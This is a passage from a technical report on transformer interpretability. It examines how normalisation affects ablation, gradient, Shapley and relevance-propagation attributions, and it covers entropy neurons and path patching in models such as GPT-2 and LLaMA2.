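### When to keep σ fixed

Recomputing σ is the right choice for predicting the effect of deleting a component. If an engineer plans to remove a head permanently to make a model smaller, σ will change in the smaller model, so the prediction has to include that change.

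Often, though, researchers ablate a component only to find out what it does, and a change in σ may then be a side effect of the method. Ahmad and colleagues show how artificial an ablation can be. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Both values are 1 away from their midpoint of 4, but setting the neuron to zero puts it 4 away, well outside the range that the two statements produce. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm during the experiment.

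*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that freezing can help. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads produce much of this behaviour, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads that take over when they are missing. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and ranked the others by how much more removing each one then mattered. The ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head 94.1% of the time. Keeping every normalisation's scale at its original value raised this to 98.3%. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average increase for the other heads fell below zero, because the change in σ had been making unrelated heads look like backups.

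Freezing σ also tends to help methods that estimate importance from gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to small changes. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) hold σ constant when calculating gradients, because otherwise the rescaling of other components hides part of a component's importance. They tested rankings of input words by deleting the top-ranked words and measuring the damage to the prediction. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, fixing σ raised the score from 0.37 to 0.59. For Qwen-2.5 3B, however, leaving σ free gave equal or better scores on all six datasets. Because the test ranks input words, it is only indirect evidence about heads and neurons.

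Freezing σ is the wrong choice when changing σ is part of what the component does. Suppose a neuron is active on some texts and inactive on others, and σ is regularly larger when it is active. That difference occurs in normal use, and resample ablation with σ recomputed can measure it. Holding σ fixed would remove this effect along with the artefact, and a neuron that influences the output only through σ would appear to do nothing.

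## Four ways to divide the credit for one logit

In the four-coordinate example, if head A, neuron N and the remaining components E were each alone in the stream, the logits they gave the target would add up to 2.894. The model's logit is 1.333. The difference of 1.561 arises because the three vectors share one divisor, which all of them help to set. This difference doesn't belong to any one component, so each attribution rule needs a convention for assigning it.

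| Rule | Question it answers | A | E | N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen σ | How much did the component add, given the divisor the model used? | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.333 |
| Removal one at a time | How far would the logit fall without the component? | 0.897 | 0.133 | −0.456 | 0.575 |
| Gradient times output | How fast does the logit change as the component's output grows or shrinks slightly? | 0.556 | 0.037 | −0.593 | 0 |
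| Shapley value | How much does the component add on average, if the sum is built up in every possible order? | 1.315 | 0.380 | −0.362 | 1.333 |

The frozen-σ row contains the normalised contributions, and the removal row contains the direct effects. The scores differ most visibly for N, which writes nothing in the target's direction but increases σ. N scores zero when σ is frozen and negative under the other three rules.

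### Averaging over every order

Direct effects don't add up to the logit because each component is removed separately from the full sum. We can instead add the components one at a time and credit each with the change in the logit when it is added. These changes always add up to the final logit, but they depend on the order in which the components are added. The Shapley value is a component's average change over all orders. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition.

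The calculation needs the logit for every subset of the components. The empty subset has a logit of 0, because RMSNorm maps a vector of zeros to itself when ε is positive.

| Components in the sum | Stream | σ | Target's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 2.000 |
| E | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 1.118 | 0.894 |
| N | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 2 | 0 |
| A and E | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 2.236 | 1.789 |
| A and N | (3, 0, 0, 4) | 2.5 | 1.200 |
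| E and N | (1, 2, 0, 4) | 2.291 | 0.436 |
| All three | (4, 2, 0, 4) | 3 | 1.333 |

Three components can join in six orders:

| Order | A | E | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, E, N | 2.000 | −0.211 | −0.456 |
| A, N, E | 2.000 | 0.133 | −0.800 |
| E, A, N | 0.894 | 0.894 | −0.456 |
| E, N, A | 0.897 | 0.894 | −0.458 |
| N, A, E | 1.200 | 0.133 | 0 |
| N, E, A | 0.897 | 0.436 | 0 |
| Average | 1.315 | 0.380 | −0.362 |

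The order E, A, N gives the same numbers as the changes in the earlier logit lens readings, because the logit lens follows the order in which the layers write.

Averaging over orders works badly with normalisation. Suppose A writes 0.003 instead of 3. The logit is then 0.438, and removing A would lower it by only 0.001, but A's Shapley value is 0.668, more than the logit itself. This happens because A comes first in two of the six orders, and RMSNorm scales any vector that is alone in the sum to the same size (ignoring ε), however small it was. An analyst can avoid this by starting from the components' average outputs instead of an empty sum, but the values then add up to the logit's difference from that starting point, not to the logit.

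Shapley values also depend on how the analyst groups the other components. If the analyst splits E into two components, one writing (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other (0, 2, 0, 0), A's value drops from 1.315 to 1.208, although neither A nor the final stream has changed. A's score under the other three rules stays the same.

The number of subsets is another obstacle. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and an embedding, which form about 10⁴⁷ subsets. At the final readout, each subset needs only an addition and a normalisation, so averaging over a random sample of orders is feasible. Letting later components respond to each change takes much more computation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, note that a complete causal account of n components requires 2ⁿ runs of the model. Their method ranks components by importance instead of dividing the output among them. It trains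 the scores behind this ranking so that the model preserves its behaviour when only the top-ranked components compute normally. On a public benchmark for locating important components, it scored 5.6 against 1.95 for the next best entry.

### Why gradient times output sums to zero

The gradient is a list of how fast the logit changes with each coordinate of the final stream. It follows from the derivative of RMSNorm given earlier. With gains of 1, y for the normalised stream and w for the token's unembedding vector,

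gradient = (1/σ) × (w − logit × y/d).

In the example σ is 3, the logit is 4/3, y is (4/3, 2/3, 0, 4/3) and d is 4, so the gradient is (5/27, −2/27, 0, −4/27). Taking the dot product with each component's output gives:

- A: 3 × 5/27 = 15/27 = 0.556
- E: 1 × 5/27 − 2 × 2/27 = 1/27 = 0.037
- N: 4 × −4/27 = −16/27 = −0.593

The scores sum to zero, and they do so for every token and every way of splitting the stream:

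1. The outputs add up to the stream x, so the scores add up to the dot product of the gradient with x. This is the rate at which the logit changes when the whole stream gets longer without changing direction.
2. The Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ. Multiplying it by x, which equals σy, gives yᵢ − yᵢ × (mean of the yⱼ²) for coordinate i.
3. After RMSNorm the mean of the squares is 1, so this is yᵢ − yᵢ = 0.

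The Jacobian therefore removes any change parallel to the stream and divides the rest of the change by σ. The same result can be written in terms of the normalised contribution:

gradient times output = normalised contribution − (c · x / |x|²) × logit.

The fractions c · x / |x|² are 12/36 for A, 8/36 for E and 16/36 for N. They add up to 1, so the deductions total exactly the logit. A and E each get half of their cross term of 6, so A's numerator of 12 is its own 9 plus 3. Mickus and colleagues used the same fraction to measure each term's importance in BERT.

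A sum of zero is correct for small changes, because the logit would not move if every component wrote a vector 1% longer. If only A's vector were 1% longer, the logit would rise by 0.0055. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.0056, while freezing σ predicts 0.0100. The gradient is less accurate when A is removed completely, predicting a fall of 0.556 when the actual fall is 0.897. Freezing σ predicts a fall of 1.000.

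Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm. When gradient-times-input scores pass backwards through the normalisation, the fraction of their total that survives is

1 − variance / (variance + ε).

With a variance of 1 and ε of one millionth, about a millionth of the credit remains. *AttnLRP*, a 2024 paper discussed below, understates the loss for these values as 99%. In an image classifier, the summed scores were almost anticorrelated with the output they were supposed to explain.

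### Restoring the total with relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of methods that pass the output score backwards through the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that each layer has its own rule for passing scores on, designed to conserve the total. The derivative of normalisation breaks conservation, so Ali and colleagues replaced it with a rule that treats σ as a constant. In code, this takes one extra instruction, "detach", which stops the gradient from flowing through the denominator. Ordinary gradient times input then gives the relevance scores.

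At the final readout, the scores are then the normalised contributions: 1.000, 0.333 and 0. Relevance propagation also applies the frozen-σ rule to the earlier normalisations, and needs further rules for attention and the MLPs. Ali and colleagues also treat attention weights as constants.

They tested the two changes separately. Starting from a text with every word replaced by an "unknown" token, they restored the words in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the correct class. On a set of short movie reviews, where higher is better, unmodified gradients scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. The normalisation rule by itself beat the attention rule on all nine datasets, which included images and molecules as well as text, so normalisation was the larger problem for these models. However,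 the test ranks inputs rather than components.

Treating σ as constant was at first a practical fix. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same rule by approximating the normalisation linearly at zero instead of at the actual input. At zero, the part of the derivative that ties coordinates together vanishes, so each output coordinate passes all of its score to the matching input coordinate. The approximation describes the layer poorly. With ε at one millionth, its slope is 1,000, whereas the actual layer multiplies by 1/σ. This doesn't affect the rule, which uses the approximation only to decide which coordinate gets the score, not how large the score is.

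*HiLRP* (2026) applies the rule to vision transformers and stops with an error if any normalisation runs without the change. This is a sensible precaution because missing a single layer can make the total badly wrong.

Conserving the total doesn't guarantee that the scores predict what happens when something is removed. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared relevance scores with the change in the output when they hid one input word at a time. Their main objection concerns how *AttnLRP* handles multiplication, where it gives each factor half of the product's score. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the result depends on the grouping:

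| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Setting each factor to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Attention contains products of this kind. You et al. built two small networks that computed the same function but grouped the multiplications differently, and the *AttnLRP* scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. They also argue that passing scores back through attention's softmax adds error. With BERT on short movie reviews, *AttnLRP* scores correlated at 0.22 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.52 for the older rule that treats attention weights as constants. On longer reviews the two methods were nearly tied, at 0.25 and 0.26. *AttnLRP* did slightly better than the older rule on the short reviews in a test that deleted words cumulatively.

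None of this counts against the normalisation rule, since both methods hold σ constant. But the model recomputes σ in the runs that produce leave-one-out scores, so better attention rules alone wouldn't make relevance propagation agree with those scores. In the four-coordinate example there is no attention left to explain, and N still gets 0 from relevance propagation and −0.456 from leave-one-out. Leave-one-out scores also don't divide up the output, since they add up to 72 in the multiplication example.

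Arora and colleagues cite a more general warning, a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about attribution methods that are linear and whose scores sum to the output. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. Methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a change therefore has to test the change.

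### Attribution patching

Testing changes individually is slow. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and measure how the answer changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that estimates all of these changes at once:

estimated change = gradient in the second run · (output in the first run − output in the second run).

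Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than individually patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Gradient times output is a special case in which the replacement is a vector of zeros. The estimate therefore has the same weakness at a normalisation. When A's output changed to (0, 0, 3, 0) earlier, the target's logit fell by 0.968, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.556. If a patch replaced the whole final stream with its negative, the logit would go from 1.333 to −1.333, but the gradient would predict no change, because the difference between the two streams is parallel to the original stream.

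Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small pieces, such as a head's output, but bad for a whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates to check with real patches. For this purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that cause such misses and proposes a correction for each.

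LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the inaccuracy, and Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Baroni and colleagues tested this directly on their version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. They used 480 name-completion prompts, each paired with versions that reordered the names, and patched the residual stream before each layer, where the approximation is known to be poor. For each layer, they summed the absolute differences between the estimated and actual effects of patching over token positions.

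Accuracy did not improve without LayerNorm. The error averaged 0.026 higher than in the control model with the same amount of fine-tuning, a difference that was effectively zero given its standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear steps, including attention's softmax and the MLPs' nonlinear functions. The zero-sum result still holds at each normalisation, but it doesn't seem to be what limits accuracy for patches this large. The experiment covers one small model and only whole-stream patches, so normalisation could still matter more when patching individual heads or neurons.

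Changing several of the gradient rules together does help. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient in attribution patching with the coefficients from relevance propagation. On 100 prompts of the same kind, the correlation between estimated and real effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Because the method treats σ, the attention weights and part of the MLPs' nonlinear functions as constants together, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from σ. Baroni and colleagues' result suggests that the other changes may account for much of it. Repeating the test with only σ held constant would settle the question.

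Other methods also combine the changes. Edin and colleagues freeze σ, even out the attention weights when calculating gradients, and divide the gradient at each multiplication by the number of factors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses relevance patching with σ and the attention weights held constant.

### Dividing a probability between layers

All four rules in the first table divide a logit, although readers usually care about the probability. Softmax makes the probability harder to divide exactly, because a component's effect on it depends on the current logits. Raising a logit by 1 changes a probability of 50% much more than one of 99%.

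*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the probability between layers instead of components. It starts from a baseline vector, the average over the text's positions, and moves in a straight line to the stream after the first chosen layer, then to the next, and so on to the final stream. Along each line it adds up the changes in the target's probability, recomputing σ and the softmax at every point. The total along a line equals the probability at its end minus the probability at its start. Each layer's share is therefore the change in probability between two logit lens readings, and the shares add up exactly to the total change from the baseline.

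For the example, assume that the target and its rival are the whole vocabulary, the starting point is a vector of zeros, and E, A and N are in successive layers. The target's probability starts at 50%:

| Layer | Probability after the layer | Share in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| E | 29.0% | −21.0 |
| A | 71.0% | +42.0 |
| N | 66.1% | −4.9 |

E gets a negative share because it favours the rival.

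Nguyen applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answering a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the word "capital" in the answer, the stream after layer 12 already accounted for 0.96 of the probability. For "anoi", the second half of "Hanoi", 0.59 came from layer 16, the last layer.

These shares show where in the network the prediction becomes readable, which isn't necessarily where the model computes it. A layer might supply everything that later layers need to compute the answer and still get a share near zero. Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores such effects and advises against using it to measure a layer's total causal effect. The shares also depend on which layers the analyst includes, because each layer's share covers all the changes since the previous layer on the list. Nguyen proposes using ablation to check whether removing the layers with large shares does the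 most damage, but doesn't report having done so.

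## Neurons that act only by changing the scale

In the four-coordinate example, neuron N writes (0, 0, 0, 4) and has a raw measure and a normalised contribution of zero for both tokens, but removing it still changes the prediction:

| | With N | Without N |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 3 | 2.236 |
| Target's logit | 1.333 | 1.789 |
| Rival's logit | 0.667 | 0.894 |
| Target's lead | 0.667 | 0.894 |
| Target's probability | 66% | 71% |
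| Entropy | 0.640 | 0.602 |
| Loss if the target is correct | 0.414 | 0.343 |
| Loss if the rival is correct | 1.081 | 1.237 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens. It is the average of −ln(probability), weighted by probability, and it is zero when one token has all the probability.

N multiplies both logits by 2.236/3, or about 0.745. The tokens stay in the same order, but the gap between their logits shrinks by about a quarter. Raising the sampling temperature, a number that divides all the logits before softmax, from 1 to 1.34 would have the same effect.

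N doesn't favour either token, since it would reduce the rival's lead if the rival were ahead. Its scores under the removal, gradient and Shapley rules are therefore negative only because the target's logit is positive.

Training might produce such a neuron because of its effect on the loss, shown in the last two rows. N raises the loss by 0.07 nats when the target is correct and lowers it by 0.16 nats when the rival is correct. It therefore lowers the average loss if the rival is correct more than about 31% of the time.

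### Finding such neurons in GPT-2

Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron whose weights stay large probably does something useful. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used this reasoning to search a replication of GPT-2 Medium. Most of the neurons with the largest weights were uninteresting, but neuron 945 in the last layer, which ranked 15th, affected the logits more evenly across tokens than any other neuron in the model. Only the final readout follows the last layer, so it was unclear what this neuron's large weights were for.

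Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly large values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Both σ and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They called the neuron an entropy neuron, though other researchers call such neurons confidence neurons.

They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.886 between the two output vectors. Raising its activation lowered both σ and the entropy. This effect depends on what other components write. In the example, a neuron that wrote (0, 0, 0, −4) would cancel N and bring σ back to 2.236, but without N it would raise σ by the same amount as N does.

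These experiments show what the neurons can do when researchers set their activations. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the model uses the neurons to express uncertainty. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation even lowered the entropy.

### Separating the path through σ

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured what such neurons do on ordinary text. They looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with long output vectors and a low value of

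LogitVar = variance, over the vocabulary, of the cosine between the neuron's output vector and each token's unembedding vector.

A low value means that the neuron pushes all the logits in roughly the same way, which softmax mostly ignores, or barely pushes them at all. They selected six neurons and replaced each one's activation with its average. They measured the change in loss once with σ recomputed and once with σ held at its original value. From these they calculated

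share through σ = 1 − (average absolute change with σ frozen) / (average absolute change with σ recomputed).

In the example, suppose the target is correct and the replacement is zero. Removing N changes the loss by 0.071 with σ recomputed and by nothing with σ frozen, so the share of its effect that comes through σ is 100%. Removing head A changes the loss by 0.521 with σ recomputed and by 0.459 with σ frozen, so its share is 12%.

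Stolfo and colleagues use "total effect" for the change with σ recomputed and "direct effect" for the change with σ frozen, as it is in a normalised contribution. For a last-layer neuron, their total effect is the same as the direct effect defined earlier in this report, except that it is measured on the loss instead of a logit.

The formula doesn't always give a fraction between 0 and 1. If the two paths change the loss in opposite directions, freezing σ can change the loss more than recomputing it does, which makes the share negative.

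On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and freezing σ removed most of the effect for some of them. The share of an entropy neuron's effect that passed through σ was typically about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

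The type of normalisation doesn't explain this split. The higher group includes both LLaMA2, which uses RMSNorm, and GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm. Pythia also uses LayerNorm but is in the lower group. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that other differences in architecture and training cause the split.

### Where entropy neurons write

A vector in GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 coordinates, and the unembedding turns it into 50,257 logits. Even a vector with a large norm can leave all of these logits almost unchanged. To explain this, Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the stream and ranks them by how much the unembedding amplifies them. The amplification drops almost to zero around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions have very little effect on the logits.

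These directions are called an effective null space. In the four-coordinate example, coordinates 3 and 4 form an exact null space for the two tokens. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to GPT-2 Small's effective null space. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, the neurons that wrote the largest fraction of their output to the model's effective null space also had the largest shares of their effect acting through σ.

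Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, may help create this space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had generally weaker amplification, and the difference was greatest for the ten or so weakest directions. They didn't test whether dropout also produces more entropy neurons.

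More recent evidence suggests that the term "null space" can be misleading. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, which use RMSNorm. Xu took the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced the stream's component along them with its average, holding σ fixed. Compared with random changes of the same length, this moved the logits less but, on average, changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

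This can happen because most of the 50,000 tokens have almost no chance of coming next. Suppose a neuron raises "cup" by 0.5 logits, lowers "glass" by 0.5 and doesn't change any other token. The variance of these changes across GPT-2's vocabulary is only about 0.00001. But if "cup" and "glass" are the two plausible continuations, the odds between them change by a factor of 2.7. Xu found that the weakly amplified directions carry a large part of the difference between the leading candidates. LogitVar counts every token equally, so a neuron with a low value may still favour one likely token over another.

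Xu's result doesn't refute the account by Stolfo and colleagues, who defined the null space more narrowly, as about 1% of the directions in most models. Xu also replaced everything in the band at once, whereas an entropy neuron writes one fixed direction. The result is also an average, and the effect varied a lot between documents. Replacing the band changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47% to 68% of them. Still, direct effects on the leading candidates might explain why less of the neurons' effect goes through σ in Pythia, which both papers tested.

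### Hedging against confident mistakes

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the strongest entropy neurons. To find out when it helps, Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average. They found that the neuron slightly increased the loss on tokens the model predicted correctly, but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one text, GPT-2 Small wrongly continued "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron's activity there reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B followed the same pattern.

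A model can predict repeated text with high confidence by copying what came next the first time. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, they capped neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first pass, and the entropy fell by up to 70%. For phrases that repeated naturally in web text, it fell by up to 20%.

The neuron's activity depends partly on an attention head in layer 5 that helps the model continue repeated sequences. When the researchers made this head attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation during the copy fell from about 9 to about 4. The head therefore affects the model's confidence partly through a neuron that contributes almost nothing to any logit difference.

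Some neurons regulate confidence without relying on σ. The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. One in Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This makes the model less confident, because it otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Token frequency neurons change the differences between logits directly, so they do show up in normalised contributions.

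### What happens when σ can't change

If entropy neurons work through σ, they should stop working in a model where σ is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this with their versions of GPT-2 Medium. They ranked last-layer neurons by the length of the output vector divided by LogitVar, and neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 were the top three in every version. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 1,000 sequences.

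In the original model, the loss rose for all three neurons, most for neuron 3144. The effect was much smaller in the control model that kept LayerNorm, and it disappeared in the model without LayerNorm. Ablating all three neurons together in the original model lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed.

The three neurons kept their long output vectors and low LogitVar in the model without LayerNorm, even though they no longer had any effect. The weights alone therefore can't show whether such a neuron has any effect.

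The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.034. The paper gives the original's error as 0.0019, but this must be a misprint for about 0.019, because its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.

Disabling these neurons probably accounts for only part of the overconfidence. A 3% fall from 2.86 is about 0.09, roughly a quarter of the difference between the two models. Some of the rest may come from fine-tuning, since the comparison is with the original model, not the control. Baroni and colleagues suggest that removing normalisation also gives the attention and MLP sublayers more variable inputs, which may make them worse at handling uncertainty.

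Baroni and colleagues also ablated the top three neurons in the control version of GPT-2 Small. This brought its entropy down to that of the version without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained. They conclude that the overconfidence has more complex causes than the loss of these neurons.

The results for GPT-2 XL are less clear:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
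| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Here the control was more confident than the model without LayerNorm, so removing LayerNorm doesn't always make a model much more confident. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three neurons made the original XL model more confident, and say this differs from the smaller models. But the fall in entropy in GPT-2 Medium is also an increase in confidence, so they may have meant that the XL model became less confident.

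### Entropy neurons in newer models

Training a model further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, often changes how confident it is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons could explain this change. The models had largely the same entropy neurons before and after the extra training, with very similar weight lengths and LogitVar, so the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain it. That seems too strong, because the same neurons could be more or less active after the extra training.

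Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, identified entropy neurons in several models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which both use RMSNorm. They selected neurons with low LogitVar and a large fraction of their output in the effective null space. They did not require large output weights, because the neurons that met these two criteria in Llama-3-8B had smaller output weights than other neurons. A neuron with small output weights needs a high activation to change σ much, so these neurons may affect confidence less than those in GPT-2.

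Tighidet and colleagues tested whether these neurons discourage copying from the prompt. They gave models prompts that made a false statement and then repeated its opening words, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" after they replaced the neurons' activations with averages.

Such changes were rare. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had given the answer it learned in training, only 0.4% switched to copying, compared with 0.2% when the researchers ablated random neurons. Among prompts where it had given some other answer, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The figure for Llama-3-8B was higher, at 6.2%. In Mistral-7B, about 9% of random sets of neurons changed the source of the answers at least as often as the entropy neurons did.

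Tighidet and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the neurons' effect through σ from the small amounts they write directly to the logits, but the switches in Llama-3-8B must have come from changes to those direct amounts. The models always gave the highest-scoring token, and RMSNorm has no offset, so a change in the final σ multiplies every logit by the same positive number and leaves the top token in place. The neurons were all in the last layer, so they couldn't have acted through a later component either.

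## Effects that pass through later components

A direct effect leaves out everything that later components do in response to a change. A later component may have been amplifying or cancelling the changed component's output, or it may now produce something that replaces it. The total effect includes these responses. To measure it, the analyst changes the component's output, reruns everything after it and compares the logits before and after the change.

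### Total and indirect effects

Suppose neuron N in the four-coordinate example is in a later layer than head A, reads only the normalised value of coordinate 1, and writes to coordinate 4 in proportion to what it reads. With A present, N reads 1.789 and writes 4. Without A, the stream at N's input is (1, 2, 0, 0), so N reads 0.894 and writes 2. The final stream is then (1, 2, 0, 2), σ is 1.5 and the target's logit is 0.667.

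| Measure of A's effect | On the target's logit | On the target's lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised contribution | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Direct effect | 0.897 | 1.103 |
| Total effect | 0.667 | 1.333 |

The indirect effect is the part that passes through later components. To compute it, the analyst leaves A's vector in the final stream but makes N respond as if A were missing. The final stream becomes (4, 2, 0, 2), σ is 2.449, and the target's logit rises from 1.333 to 1.633. Effects are measured as falls in the logit, so A's indirect effect is −0.300. The direct and indirect effects sum to 0.597 rather than the total effect of 0.667 because the two changes interact in the final normalisation.

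These definitions come from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. The variables along a route are called mediators. McGrath and colleagues point out that neural networks are unusually convenient for this, because researchers know the complete causal structure and can rerun the model with any change. But most of the variables have no obvious meaning, which is a difficulty for the analysis.

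Only components at the last position can directly affect the prediction of the next token. A head at an earlier position writes to a different stream, so it can affect the prediction only through a later attention head, and its direct contribution to the logit is exactly zero.

### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied such a case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the main alternative is the repeated subject, "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

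They found 26 heads that account for most of this behaviour. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads bring in this information ("S" stands for subject).
3. Also at the last position, name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and write a vector that raises its logit.

The S-inhibition heads affect the output by changing the name movers' queries, and therefore where the name movers attend. They aren't among the few heads with large direct effects, but they control which name the model favours. When Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with those from a sentence in which the two names had swapped roles, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

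### Isolating one route

Wang and colleagues traced these connections with path patching, which measures the influence of a sender head on a chosen receiver, such as the name movers' queries:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the sender's output taken from the other version and all other heads fixed at their original outputs.
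3. Record what the receiver computes from this altered stream.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond.

The change in the logit difference measures how much the route from sender to receiver matters. If the receiver is the final stream, Wang and colleagues call the result the head's direct effect. But they let MLPs and normalisations respond in the second step, so their figure, unlike the direct effect defined earlier, includes routes through MLPs.

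Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. If a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream, the result is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each occurrence its own copy,

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀,

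lets the analyst change the input along one path and leave the others alone. Changing only x₃, for example, tests the path that goes through both layers.

This makes it possible to test a whole explanation by feeding other text into every path that should not matter if the explanation is correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. In the standard account, an induction head relies on one earlier head that marks each token with the token before it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, which shows that an explanation can include the right heads but miss much of what passes between them.

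### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before the removal, now raised the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Two negative name movers normally lower the correct name's logit. After the removal, one lowered it less and the other raised it.

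Gong and colleagues similarly found that removing the three name movers changed a margin of 2.57 logits by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this redundancy, since randomly removing values during training could lead a model to develop backup components. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

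"The Hydra Effect" measures the total effect of removing a layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It replaces one layer's attention or MLP output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Because this should also deprive later layers of information, the total effect was expected to be at least as large as the layer's normalised contribution, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

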